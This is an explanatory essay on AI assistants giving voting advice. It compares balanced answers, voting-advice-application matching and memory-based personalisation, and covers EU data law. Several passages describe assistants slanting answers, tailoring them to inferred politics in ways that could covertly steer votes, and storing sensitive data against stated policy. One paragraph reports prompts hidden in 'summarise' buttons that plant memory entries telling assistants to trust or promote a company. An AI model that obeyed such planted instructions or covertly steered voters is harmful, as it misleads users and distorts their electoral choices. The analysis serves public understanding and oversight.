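This is good evidence that people approve of neutrality when they think about it, but weaker evidence of what they would choose while filling out a ballot. The participants were rating answers for a survey, and the questions were about issues, not which candidate to support. Hall points to other research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though they ended up less informed, and suspects that users are torn between wanting neutrality and wanting agreement. The models are also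 from 2025 or earlier, though the Washington Post's test suggests that the leftward tilt persisted in mid-2026.

### The same treatment or the same words

Giving everyone literally the same answer would serve Carol badly. Suppose ChatGPT had one standard comparison for the Ohio race, which covered immigration, abortion, crime, health care and foreign policy before it reached the cost of living, where it correctly said that both main candidates promise to bring prices down. Every sentence could be accurate and fair to both, and Carol still wouldn't know which of them would do more about her rent.

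Supporters of the view can avoid this by promising equal treatment instead of equal wording. The assistant applies the same rules to every voter, and the substance of its answer depends on the question, not on the voter's politics. Carol gets a detailed comparison of the candidates on rents and prices, and someone worried about the border gets one on immigration that is just as detailed and as candid about both candidates. This is closer to Anthropic's promise of equal depth and rigour.

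One can check for equal treatment by changing Carol's church, job or party while keeping her message the same. The assistant should still give the same facts about each candidate, with the same emphasis. It does no harm by writing in Spanish for one voter, writing more briefly for another, or using an address to find the right race.

Emphasis is the easiest of these to get wrong. If ChatGPT remembers that Carol once asked for a church reading and adds a paragraph on abortion, the paragraph may be accurate, but it draws her attention from rent to an issue she never raised, and that could help one candidate. A rule of thumb in Anthropic's constitution would catch this. It says that Claude may be manipulating someone if it influences them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that they would be upset to discover. Carol might well be upset to learn that ChatGPT brought up abortion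 in an answer about her rent because she had once asked for a church reading.

Equal treatment is harder to apply when voters mention their politics. During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day from July to November, and collected more than 16 million responses. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" changed the answers to varying degrees. Some of that may be harmless, since a voter who gives their party could reasonably expect to hear where a candidate departs from the party line. But the assistant treats voters unequally if it uses their party to choose which of a candidate's failings to mention.

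Sarah Cen, the study's lead author, suggested to Kulp that assistants start with a fairly generic answer and adapt later ones to the conversation. For Carol, the assistant might first set out what each candidate proposes on rents, wages and taxes, then ask what she would like the government to do about rent. This takes longer than recommending a candidate straight away, which Cen sees as an advantage. It also means that anything personal in the second answer comes from something Carol has just chosen to say.

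By then, though, the balanced answer is hard to distinguish from matching. If Carol replies that she wants rent control, and only one candidate supports it, any fair comparison will show her which one. ChatGPT could avoid naming that candidate as the closest to her view, but that would protect her from very little. Naming the candidate also wouldn't commit the assistant to an opinion on rent control. Anthropic makes a similar point about tarot, saying that Claude can explain what a card means without endorsing tarot, as long as the context makes the framework clear. In the same way, an assistant can tell Chris Johnson which candidate is the most libertarian without taking a position on libertarianism.

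The two views differ more when the voter's priorities conflict. Suppose one candidate has the better plan for Carol's rent and the other would do more about her grocery bills. To name a candidate, the assistant would have to decide how much each matters to her. A supporter of the balanced answer would have the assistant explain the trade-off and let Carol weigh it.

### When the facts favour one side

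Balance can also mislead. Suppose one candidate claims that rents in Ohio fell last year, but reliable figures show that they rose. An assistant that presents this as a disagreement between the candidates creates false balance by treating a well-established fact and its denial as equally credible. Carol would be worse informed than if she had read the figures alone, and the candidate who got them wrong would benefit.

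The usual reply is that the assistant need only be neutral in disputes about values. It should state plainly that rents rose, and stay neutral on whether tenants' security matters more than owners' freedom to set prices. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be factually accurate, and to try to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

This reply deals with the simplest cases but works less well for the choice of facts, which can slant an answer even when each fact is true. The Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty argued about values, but its omissions included the factual question of whether executions deter crime. An assistant that is neutral only about values still needs a rule for which facts to include. The best available rule is to include whatever an informed supporter of either candidate would consider important, with the evidence for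 it.

Many of the questions that matter to Carol are factual but unsettled, such as whether a building programme would lower her rent within a few years, or how far rent control would discourage new housing. Giving each side equal space would hide any difference in the strength of the evidence. The assistant should report how strong the evidence is and where researchers disagree, even if one candidate's plan comes out ahead. Equal treatment means holding both plans to the same standard, so that the assistant's account of the evidence would stay the same if the candidates swapped plans.

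Some readers will see such an answer as biased anyway. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might come across as slanted. This is a serious weakness of using readers' ratings as a target. In the study, models instructed to be neutral used more words like "complex" and "balance". Those words suit a question like the death penalty, but they would be misleading in an answer about whether rents rose. A company that trained its assistant only to seem fair could end up teaching it to be vague about facts that one party dislikes.

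Cautious answers can also be slanted. Harrison notes that a neutral stance may reinforce the status quo. If ChatGPT attaches warnings to every unfamiliar proposal but not to existing policy, the candidate who wants less change will look safer. Carol's rent has gone up twice under existing policy, so a fair comparison would include the likely downsides of keeping it.

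## The case for matching candidates to the priorities a voter states

A fair comparison of the Ohio candidates would still leave Carol to decide how their differences add up to one vote, which is what she asked for help with. Supporters of matching think ChatGPT should help by finding out what she wants on the issues she cares about, comparing that with what each candidate would do, and telling her who comes closest. They think it should not consider her union or her church unless she brings them up. A voter with the opposite wishes would get the opposite answer, so in principle the assistant takes no side of its own.

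Websites have matched voters to parties in this way since the 1990s, and the people who build them have already met most of the problems an assistant would face.

### How voting advice applications work

A voting advice application asks the user to agree or disagree with a list of policy statements, compares the answers with those of the parties or candidates, and shows which are closest. More than 80 countries have had at least one, according to *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026). The Dutch StemWijzer had 6,500 users when it went online in 1998 and over 9 million in 2023. Germans used Wahl-O-Mat about 26 million times before the federal election of 2025.

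The makers first look for statements on which the parties disagree. According to the explainer *Bundestag election* (2025), about 20 voters aged 18 to 26 went through manifestos and media statements and drafted 80 to 100 statements for the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat. The parties answered them, and the team kept 38. The University of Siegen adds that statistical calculations guide the final choice, because a statement on which all the parties agree can't help anyone decide. "The government should bring down the cost of living" wouldn't help Carol choose in Ohio, since both of her candidates would agree with it. StemWijzer's 30 statements for the 2025 Dutch election covered subjects such as house-building, migration and mortgage tax relief, according to ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025).

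Next, someone has to decide where each party stands. Wahl-O-Mat's answers and reasons come only from the parties, according to *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025), a press release from the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), which runs it. Political scientists check the answers and ask a party to revise any that look inconsistent, according to *In use millions of times*, by the design firm 3pc. Without such checks, parties can cheat. *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* (Stockinger, Maas and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Finnish newspaper that runs one of these applications noticed at least one party that seemed to be choosing its answers to land in an empty corner of the map that shows users where the parties are.

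EU&I, an application for European Parliament elections, gives the parties less control. Its experts place each party using manifestos, interviews and other documents, and the party also places itself. If the two placements differ, the party has to supply more evidence, and according to EU&I's *How does it work*, the country team makes the final decision. Germany's Real-O-Mat uses the parties' voting records in parliament instead of their answers.

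The scoring can be simple enough to do by hand. In Wahl-O-Mat, a party gets 2 points for giving the same answer as the user, 1 point if one of them is neutral and the other isn't, and 0 if they disagree. Users can mark a statement as important, which doubles its points. If they skip a statement, it isn't counted for any party.

The bpb's scoring guide, *Rechenmodell* (2022), works through the example of a user who skips two statements and gives seven others double weight. The closest party gets 54 of a possible 86 points, or 62.8%, and the next gets 57.0%. Without the double weights, the scores would have been 62.5% and 54.2%, so the weighting hardly mattered. With 36 answers and no weight above two, a single answer can't change the result much. An assistant working from two or three remarks in a chat has much less information to average.

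The recommendation also depends on the distance formula. The Swiss application smartvote used straight-line distance until 2025 and now adds up the differences issue by issue, according to its page *Voting recommendation*. Suppose one candidate is 6 points away from a voter on one issue and agrees exactly on two others, while a rival is 3 points away on all three. Adding the differences gives 6 for the first candidate and 9 for the rival, so the first is closer. With straight-line distance, the distances are 6 and about 5.2, so the rival is closer. Straight-line distance gives extra weight to large disagreements, and data about the candidates can't show whether it should. Stockinger and colleagues cite research in which recommendations differed by up to 90% depending on the distance formula.

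### The Lausanne Declaration

In May 2013, about thirty political scientists met in Lausanne and drew up a code of conduct for voting advice applications. The resulting Lausanne Declaration is still the only attempt at common quality standards for these applications, according to Marschall, Fivaz and colleagues in *Quality Standards of Voting Advice Applications*.

*A normative set of criteria to increase political competence through Voting Advice Applications* discusses the articles that matter most for advice in a declaration on these applications. Under Article 4.2, makers should take care that the design "does not favour a party/candidate in a systematic manner". Under Article 5.1, they should ideally disclose their assumption that agreement on issues shows how close a voter is to a party. Under Article 5.4, they should document the matching algorithm and explain it clearly to users.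 The declaration also calls for statements that are relevant and reveal the main lines of political competition.

An assistant could meet Article 5.1 by telling Carol in one sentence that it compared the candidates only on policy. Article 5.4 is much harder to meet because, while the bpb can print its table of points, ChatGPT has no fixed formula to publish. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini on the survey answers of German voters, identifies this lack of transparency as the main drawback of using chatbots as voting aids.

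One way around this problem is to have the model do less. It could turn Carol's words into positions on a few issues and show them to her so that she could correct any misunderstanding. Ordinary software could then compare her positions with a published table of the candidates' positions, and anyone could check the comparison. Somebody would have to publish such tables, and Andrew Hall suggests that election commissions or nonpartisan groups do so in a format that AI systems can read.

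Marschall and colleagues consider the declaration largely outdated and want to modernise it, partly because of chatbots. Its three articles on fairness, assumptions and methods are still a reasonable test for an assistant that recommends candidates.

### How the weights choose the party

Political scientists often describe matching with a salience-weighted proximity formula, in which salience means how much an issue matters to the voter. Atkinson and Saproza use this version:

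congruence with party j = −Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position on it, and the weight wᵢ is how important the issue is to the voter. The formula multiplies the absolute distance between voter and party on each issue by that issue's weight, adds up the results, and puts a minus sign in front. Perfect agreement scores zero, and the party with the score nearest zero is the best match.

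Lena is an imaginary German voter with views on the three issues in the survey that Atkinson and Saproza used. Each issue has a scale from 1 to 11. On tax, 1 means lower taxes and fewer social services, and 11 means more services and higher taxes. On immigration, 1 means making it easier and 11 means restricting it. On climate, 1 means fighting climate change comes first and 11 means economic growth does.

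| | Tax | Immigration | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's position | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Party A's position | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Party B's position | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Distance from Lena to A | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Distance from Lena to B | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose Lena cares most about tax and gives the issues weights of 5, 2 and 3. Party A scores −(5×1 + 2×5 + 3×1) = −18 and party B scores −(5×5 + 2×0 + 3×3) = −34, so A is the better match.

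Now suppose she cares mainly about immigration, with weights of 1, 5 and 1. Party A scores −(1×1 + 5×5 + 1×1) = −27, and party B scores −(1×5 + 5×0 + 1×3) = −8. B wins easily, although neither Lena's opinions nor the parties' positions have changed.

With equal weights of 1, the parties almost tie, at −7 for A and −8 for B. If the weights on tax and climate stay at 1, B overtakes A once the weight on immigration passes 1.2. Doubling the weight on immigration, as Wahl-O-Mat allows, would therefore change the recommendation.

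So whoever sets the weights picks the party. If Lena has given her positions but not her weights, an assistant with memory might see that she once asked about a shelter for asylum seekers near her home, conclude that immigration is her main worry, and recommend B. If it had picked out a chat about her mother's care-home fees instead, it might have recommended A. The assistant could be right about all her opinions and both parties' programmes and still have decided her vote with a guess about her priorities. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may also weight issues according to assumptions picked up from its training data.

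Voting advice applications mostly let users set the weights, but they still have to choose a starting point, and few people think every issue matters equally. *A normative set of criteria* criticises this approach. Letting users double an issue's weight is crude, since nobody checks that they consider it exactly twice as important, and the paper suggests using voter surveys or a learning algorithm to estimate better-fitting weights. This is a good argument for inferring weights, because it aims to respect how voters really think. But the paper also objects to methods whose reasons researchers can't trace, which clearly includes an assistant silently guessing a user's weights from a year of chats.

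The objection is much weaker if the voter can see the guess and change it. The bpb's guide *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?* describes a page called "Tuning", where users can change their positions and weights and see how the result changes. An assistant could do something similar in one sentence, by telling Lena that A is slightly closer unless immigration matters more to her than the other two issues.

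Missing positions raise the same problem as missing weights. Adam Johnson, the West Virginian who usually votes Republican but is on the left on immigration, would get a poor match from an assistant that assumed he held the usual Republican view on every issue he hadn't mentioned. Wahl-O-Mat leaves out any statement a voter skips, and an assistant could do the same with any issue on which a voter hasn't given a position.

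### Hall's four principles

Hall, who has also tested chatbots' voting advice in Japan, wrote *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* for the newsletter Free Systems. The article proposes four principles for an AI voting adviser. An adviser that followed them would do more than a voting advice application does.

An assistant should rely on the values a voter states rather than guess at them. If a voter says they care about fiscal responsibility, the assistant should not decide from their age or phrasing that they really care about something else, or try to talk them into other priorities.

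The second is to check candidates' claims independently, which Hall considers the biggest gap in current assistants. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 about a congressional primary in Florida, its summary presented one candidate's claim to care about affordability as fact. The model had not checked his voting record, what economists thought of his proposals, or whether his donors' interests conflicted with his promises. Such a summary wouldn't help Carol choose, and it rewards campaigns for filling the web with pleasant text for chatbots to find, as they once learned to write for search engines.

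The third principle, which supporters of the balanced answer share, is to separate disagreements about facts from those about values. Hall wants the assistant to leave questions of value to the user but to report what the best research has found on factual questions, such as whether immigration lowers wages, even if the user won't like it.

The assistant should also be open about uncertainty. In races for minor offices, a candidate's own website may be almost the only source, and the assistant should tell the voter so instead of summarizing it confidently.

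These principles are in some tension. The proximity formula takes the voter's positions as given, but a position usually mixes values with beliefs about what works. Carol might favour rent control because she wants tenants to be secure and expects it to keep rents down. If the assistant follows the third principle and tells her what economists have found about rent control's effect on new building, she may change her mind, and her best match may change too. Hall accepts this, and it seems right, since a voter who wants lower rents is badly served by a match based on a mistake about how to get them. But it means an assistant can fully respect Carol's values and still have a lot of influence over her vote.

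The second principle also gives the assistant more power than a website like Wahl-O-Mat has. Deciding whether a senator's record supports a promise takes judgement, and a biased model could judge one party's promises more strictly than the other's. Voting advice applications avoid most of this problem by printing the parties' own answers, though those answers are sometimes spin. Hall's adviser would be more useful than these applications if it judged fairly, but an unfair one would do more harm. A sensible compromise is for the assistant to show the relevant votes and their dates next to each promise, so that Carol can disagree with its reading.

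### Rules for advice instead of a ban

If weights decide the recommendation, anyone who can influence them has a way to win votes. In a commentary for Tech Policy Press, Marie Erikson starts with advertising. OpenAI has been testing ads in ChatGPT, and she worries that chatbots could suggest sponsored political content in their answers or let campaigns tailor their messages to narrow groups of voters.

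Erikson would regulate voting advice rather than ban it, and thinks Brazil's blanket ban misses a chance to reach people who would never read a manifesto. Erikson would start by extending the rules on political advertising. Many countries already require political advertisements to name who authorised them, and Erikson would also make platforms, including chatbots, show users when and how an advertisement was targeted at them. The European Union has a similar rule, but the main platforms responded by refusing all political advertisements there, so Erikson advises other countries to work out the details with the companies.

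Companies would also have to write policies on elections and voting advice, including measures against bias and error. Independent auditors would then examine the policies, the safeguards and the quality of the advice. A politically independent agency could oversee the audits. Where none exists, as in Canada, universities or civil society groups could do the work at first, with money and data from governments or the companies. Few voters would read the results, but journalists would, as they did when the Dutch data protection authority published its tests.

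The proposal suits matching better than the other kinds of help an assistant might give. An auditor can give an assistant sets of positions and weights, calculate the closest candidate for each, and count how often the assistant picks the same one. A balanced summary has no such correct answer to check against. But the rule on advertising would catch only paid influence. It would miss an assistant that gives immigration too much weight because of its training data, since there would be no sponsor to disclose.

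### What distance leaves out

People choose candidates for many reasons that the formula leaves out. *A normative set of criteria* points out that many voters go by party loyalty, a leader's charisma or cues from people around them. Atkinson and Saproza mention that their three issues could not capture the damage Germany's liberal party suffered from being in an unpopular coalition. Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) note in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* that policy statements are also a poor guide to whether a candidate is trustworthy.

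Some voters don't want the candidate whose policies are nearest their own. Suppose a voter at 7 on the immigration scale, slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint, chooses between a candidate at 5 and one at 11. The candidate at 5 is nearer, but the voter may prefer the one at 11 because that candidate would at least move policy in the direction the voter wants and is unlikely to get everything through the legislature. Researchers call this directional voting, and some applications use it in their scoring, alone or combined with proximity.

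The formula also leaves out a candidate's chances of winning. That hardly matters to Carol if only two candidates can win. But Robert Siebelink has 61 candidates for governor on his ballot. His closest match might have no chance, and he might prefer the closest match among the five or six who could win.

An assistant can partly address this by letting voters state these things as priorities too. If Carol wants a senator who gets laws passed, the assistant can compare what each candidate has achieved in office. If she cares about honesty, it can report convictions, ethics findings and broken promises, though it can't defensibly rate honesty on a scale from 1 to 11. The assistant should also mention a serious scandal even if she hasn't asked, because a balanced comparison would include it.

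Matching also lets the assistant avoid claiming too much. Carol asked which candidate she should support, but matching can only show which one is closer to her stated priorities. Telling her to support the first candidate implies that the assistant has also weighed character, competence and everything else. The assistant can instead say, "On rent and food prices, the first candidate is closer to what you've told me," which is a claim about policy that she can check.

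### Asking before matching

Matching assumes that voters know what they want. One reader who replied to Hall's article guessed that 95% haven't thought clearly about the relevant issues, and argued that an adviser built around declared values would be useless to them. The worry is reasonable, and the use of voting advice applications is little evidence against it, because they attract people who are already interested in politics. In one survey reported in *Bundestag election*, over 90% of Wahl-O-Mat users already had a general idea of how they would vote.

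Carol is in between. In the formula's terms, she has given the assistant a weight on the cost of living but no position. The assistant can guess her position, perhaps from her union job, or ask her.

The reader proposed that the assistant accept whatever preference the voter can state clearly, find the candidates who share it, and then ask about other subjects on which those candidates differ. Similarly, according to the Flemish broadcaster VRT, Belgium's Stemtest 2024 included five extra "shoot-out" statements for every pair of parties, all on points where the two had given different answers.

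Carol has two main candidates to choose between, so the assistant only needs to ask her questions that separate them. It could look for rent and price policies the candidates disagree on, and ask whether she would rather the government limited rent increases or made it easier to build homes. If one candidate matched her views better on rent and the other on groceries, the assistant could ask which worries her more, so that it wouldn't have to guess how much weight to give each.

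A conversation also lets people ask what a question means before they answer. Zhu and colleagues built a chatbot that worked this way for the 2024 European election. German users first asked it whatever they liked, then chose parties and topics, and responded to ten statements in their own words. The chatbot explained how each response compared with the parties' positions, then ranked the parties at the end. Garzia and colleagues report that voting advice applications with a built-in chatbot leave users less confused than those without one.

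This also partly answers a philosophical complaint, reported by Zhu and colleagues, that voting advice applications treat citizens as "policy shoppers" with fixed tastes, when democracy should help people discuss and refine their opinions. Someone who has to explain what they want from housing policy may work out for the first time what they think about it.

A person who forms an opinion while answering questions is easily swayed by the questions. Fossen and Van Der Brink (2016) state their view of existing applications in their title, *When using voter advice applications citizens should be aware that they reflect the political assumptions of their developers*. Ladner adds in *Normative and Ethical Perspectives on Voting Advice Applications* that whoever picks the issues defines the political space and makes small parties take positions on matters that may be irrelevant to them. According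 to Utrecht University's leaflet *Hulp bij de stemhulp*, Dutch applications give the same person different advice partly because their topics overlap only a little. The leaflet recommends filling in more than one.

An assistant makes this worse in one respect, because it writes a new question for each voter in private, in a second or two, whereas the team behind Wahl-O-Mat argues for weeks over 38 statements that everyone can read. Carol may well agree if the assistant asks about "protecting tenants from rent increases" but may not if it asks about "government price controls", even though both phrases could describe the same bill.

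Any way of asking a question frames it, but an assistant can keep the effect small. It could use a public bank of tested questions, so that everyone who mentions rent gets the same questions in the same words. Carol could choose the topics, add one that the assistant missed, or decline to answer. The assistant should not use stored facts about her to choose the questions or to match her with a candidate.

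Wahl-O-Mat users consider 38 statements, but someone typing to an assistant on a phone may give up after three or four questions, and a match based on so few answers can easily change with the next one. Garzia and colleagues describe an algorithm, tested in simulations, that estimates how likely a recommendation is to change when a user has left questions unanswered. An assistant could use this estimate to decide when to stop asking. If one more answer might put the other Senate candidate ahead, it should ask Carol another question or tell her that the two are too close to separate.

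## The case for using everything the assistant knows

With matching, Carol may have to type in her income, rent and overtime hours to get a useful answer about prices, even though ChatGPT may already have most of that from a year of helping her with chores. Supporters of the fourth view think it should use what it has, because a friend who knew her well wouldn't pretend to have forgotten her job when she asked how to vote.

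### What a well-informed adviser can do

The case is strongest when a policy affects people differently depending on their circumstances. Suppose one Senate candidate wants a tax credit that refunds half of any rent above 30% of a tenant's income, and the other wants to stop taxing overtime pay. ChatGPT knows from earlier chats that Carol earns $42,000, including $3,000 in overtime, and pays $1,200 a month in rent. Her rent is $14,400 a year, which is $1,800 more than 30% of her income, so the credit would be worth $900 to her. If she pays tax at 12%, the overtime plan would save her $360. Few voters would work this out for themselves, and a voter guide printed for all of Ohio couldn't include a calculation for each of them.

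Memory also saves Carol from describing her life again for every race on a long ballot. People with money can pay an accountant to tell them what a tax plan would cost them, and an assistant could tell people who can't afford an accountant.

### Who defends it

Few people defend this view for choosing candidates. The clearest argument in print is AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*. It describes a hypothetical assistant "continuously attuned to your political preferences" that could advise people on donations, ballot measures and candidates. The assistant wouldn't need to consult someone whose past behaviour made their position on a ballot question clear, but otherwise it would ask. The excerpt also argues that such help could narrow the gap in participation between richer and poorer citizens.

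Most of the excerpt is about a more radical idea, software that votes on laws for its owner. Similarly, Schneier on Security's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a phone that votes continually on its owner's behalf, based on their views, and Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate so that countries could return to direct democracy. These are arguments for relying less on elected politicians, so they only indirectly support using a chatbot to help Carol elect one. The World Economic Forum's *Avoid the politics and let artificial intelligence decide your vote* (2019) is closer to Carol's case. It describes a tool that would use a voter's browsing history, shopping habits and location instead of asking them questions.

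The companies don't make the case either. Their chief executives promise personal advisers for investments and medical treatment, but politics is "curiously missing" from the pitch, as Hall notes in Free Systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI came close to making the case when he said that if a user wants ChatGPT to be conservative, "it should reflect you", according to CJR. But he was describing users who ask for a slant, and Carol hasn't asked for one.

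*Use AI This Election*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the closest thing to a working example, though it did not involve an assistant's memory. Before California's June 2026 primary, the blogger typed out a political self-description, including three favourite writers, and asked Claude for advice on each race. In five of ten difficult races, Claude recommended the candidate the blogger eventually voted for, and in three others it recommended the blogger's second choice. Claude's advice may have caused some of that agreement, since the blogger read it before voting.

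### Three uses of the same facts

An assistant can use what it knows about Carol to explain how a policy would affect her, to choose which issues to raise first, or to choose which candidate to favour. The arguments for these three uses differ a lot, although the image of the well-informed friend makes them look like one service.

Using what the assistant knows about Carol helps it explain how each voting choice would affect her. It needs to know only her circumstances and doesn't have to guess her values, and she can check the sums. The assistant would use the same method to work out figures for a landlord who asked the same question, so it would still be treating voters equally.

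Even so, the $900 needs context. Landlords might respond to the credit by raising rents, and economists would disagree about how much. Giving Carol a dollar figure also nudges her to vote based on her own finances, when she may care more about tenants who are poorer than she is. The assistant should estimate how both candidates' plans would affect her finances, say how uncertain those estimates are, and mention who else gains and who pays.

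The case for using memory to choose the issues is weaker. Nobody can read about every issue in every race, and a renter probably does want to hear about housing. But, as Lena's example showed, the choice of issues partly determines which candidate a voter picks. ChatGPT could answer Carol on prices and then offer to add the candidates' positions on overtime, since she once asked about it, instead of opening with labour law because of the union contract. This would delay her by only a few seconds.

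The case mostly fails when the assistant would use what it knows to choose a side. A friend who knows Carol's politics has usually talked about politics with her, but ChatGPT never has and can only predict her views from facts about her that tend to correlate with political views.

Predicting Carol's vote is also different from advising her. Even if ChatGPT could forecast her vote perfectly, naming that candidate would only tell her what she was already going to do, including any mistake she was about to make. A defender could reply that the assistant should predict how she would vote after studying the race carefully. That is a better target, but a company couldn't test the prediction because there is no record of how a better-informed Carol voted.

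### Guessing politics from a job or a church

The best argument for using inferred traits is that people like Carol won't think to mention everything that bears on their vote. What people do may also reflect their views more accurately than what they tell a survey. The World Economic Forum article suggests that a tool that reads someone's digital footprint might even change the mind of a lifelong party loyalist.

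But behaviour reflects what people can afford and where they work, as well as what they want. Carol may rent because she can't afford to buy, and her workplace may have had a union before she arrived. Neither fact shows whether she supports rent control or stronger unions.

The church reading is worse evidence, because ChatGPT can only use it to infer her politics from how other churchgoers vote. If 65% of people at churches like hers vote Republican, a guess that any one of them does will be wrong for 35% of them. Those members disagree with most of their group, and they may have the most reason to want advice from outside it.

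*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) gives some idea of how much richer data would help. During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with their age, sex, education, location and declared politics. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same characteristics.

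The best model was right 77% of the time and the next best about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also mostly beat a rule that assumed everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their side. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one he hadn't made, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. So a personal profile can reveal preferences that party loyalty doesn't.

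These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and today's would probably do better, especially with a year of chats. But they were given the volunteers' declared politics, which Carol has never told ChatGPT, and the best of them still got almost one choice in four wrong. All six also predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. An assistant with the same weakness would give worse advice to the groups it predicted less accurately.

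The stored facts can also be wrong. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used a language model to judge whether each of ChatGPT's memories followed from what the user had written. The model rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though a few of the last group may have come from uploaded files that the model didn't have access to. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." That inference does no harm in a playlist, but a similar leap from a request for a church reading to "User is devout" could do some harm in a voting answer, particularly if Carol was choosing the reading for her sister's wedding.

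Even a description that a user writes to get voting advice can mislead an assistant. When the Astral Codex Ten blogger mentioned wanting more housing built, Claude treated the blogger as a single-issue voter. It also gave too much weight to the word "liberal" and steered away from Republicans. Claude was working from the blogger's own words about politics, and nothing in Carol's history is nearly as relevant.

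### Loops and old opinions

Hidden tailoring can also reinforce the guess it is based on. Suppose ChatGPT guesses that Carol leans Democratic and describes the Democrat a little more warmly. She asks two follow-up questions about that candidate, and ChatGPT's memory records her interest. At the next election the guess looks better supported, even though she never told ChatGPT her politics. In a small test, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found that ChatGPT's answers to unrelated questions followed the politics it could infer from memory.

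AI Frontiers concedes that people could lose any conviction of their own if they start to accept an AI's version of what they think, rather than forming their political views through education, discussion and debate. It warns that this could push people towards extremes or entrench the parties.

Outsiders can tamper with an assistant's memory too. CJR reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described more than fifty prompts, from 31 companies, hidden in buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. The prompts were instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A political campaign could try the same thing, and an assistant that uses everything it remembers would use the planted instructions too.

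People also change their minds. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) describes Sylvia, a fictional voter whose "voting avatar" has learned her politics from her emails, social media and earlier votes. When the avatar proposes a vote on a climate bill, it shows a yellow warning that the vote conflicts with positions she took on the energy market two months before. Sylvia ignores the warning. The avatar shows her the conflict and leaves the decision to her, whereas an assistant that silently averaged her old and new opinions would just give her a slightly different answer.

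AI Frontiers suggests that a proxy guess its owner's view on a new question, check the guess with them, and use its mistakes to learn how often to ask. This works if the proxy keeps checking even when its confidence is high. If a voter supported rent control for ten years but dropped the idea last month, the proxy could be confident that they still support it. A proxy that checks only when it is uncertain would then miss the change.

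### Political opinions in European data law

European law restricts some of these uses. It would protect a renter in Vienna with the same chat history as Carol, but it doesn't protect Carol in Ohio. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, or data in any of the other sensitive categories, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

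The most relevant exception is explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. For political opinions, that consent must usually be specific, fully informed and freely given, according to Fox Rothschild's *European Data Protection Board issues statement on data processing in political campaigns* (2019). Another exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public, which would not normally include a private chat.

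The rule on special-category data also applies when a company infers a user's politics instead of asking. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of guidelines from the EU's data protection board, a company is processing special-category data if it assumes someone is likely to vote for a party because they visited a page with liberal opinions. But a user merely stating that they visited a place popular with people of a certain religion would not generally count, according to another firm, Bird & Bird. Whether a fact is sensitive can therefore depend on how a company uses it. For example, the fact that a user rents an apartment becomes sensitive if the assistant uses it to infer how they vote.

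The accuracy of the guess doesn't matter either. In *Special category data*, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) gives the example of a political party that infers voters' religion from their names so that it can send them festival cards. The party is processing special-category data however confident it is in its guesses.

From 2017, Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to estimate people's party affinities from socio-demographic criteria. One man sued for €1,000 because he felt upset and exposed on learning that it had linked him to a party, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023). Austria's Supreme Court held that the estimate attributed a political opinion to him and was unlawful without his explicit consent, according to the law firm CMS (2023). The EU court ruled that a breach of data protection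 law alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation, but that the harm need not be serious.

The regulator's own case against the company ended in 2026 with a €13 million fine. GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* explains that the company had calculated how likely about 2.2 million people were to be interested in each party's advertising and sold some of the results.

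If ChatGPT saved "probably votes Social Democrat" about a Viennese renter who had never said so, the entry would look a lot like one in the postal company's files. If the model made that guess while writing an answer and never saved it, Article 9 of the GDPR would probably apply too, because the GDPR covers using data as well as storing it. But the rule would be harder to enforce, since there would be no file for a regulator to find.

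OpenAI's stated policy is stricter than its practice has been. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, ChatGPT is not supposed to save sensitive information unless the user explicitly asks it to. The researchers nevertheless found special-category data in 7% of entries, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. (CJR's overview gives the share as 28%, but that is the figure for personal data of any kind, including names.)

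The EU's data rules may change. EU governments agreed on a position for revising them on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and must still negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### A menu of perspectives

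Hall would let voters choose a slant openly. Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a perspective chosen from the prototype's menu, such as a libertarian's, as "a tool you pick up, not a filter you can't see."

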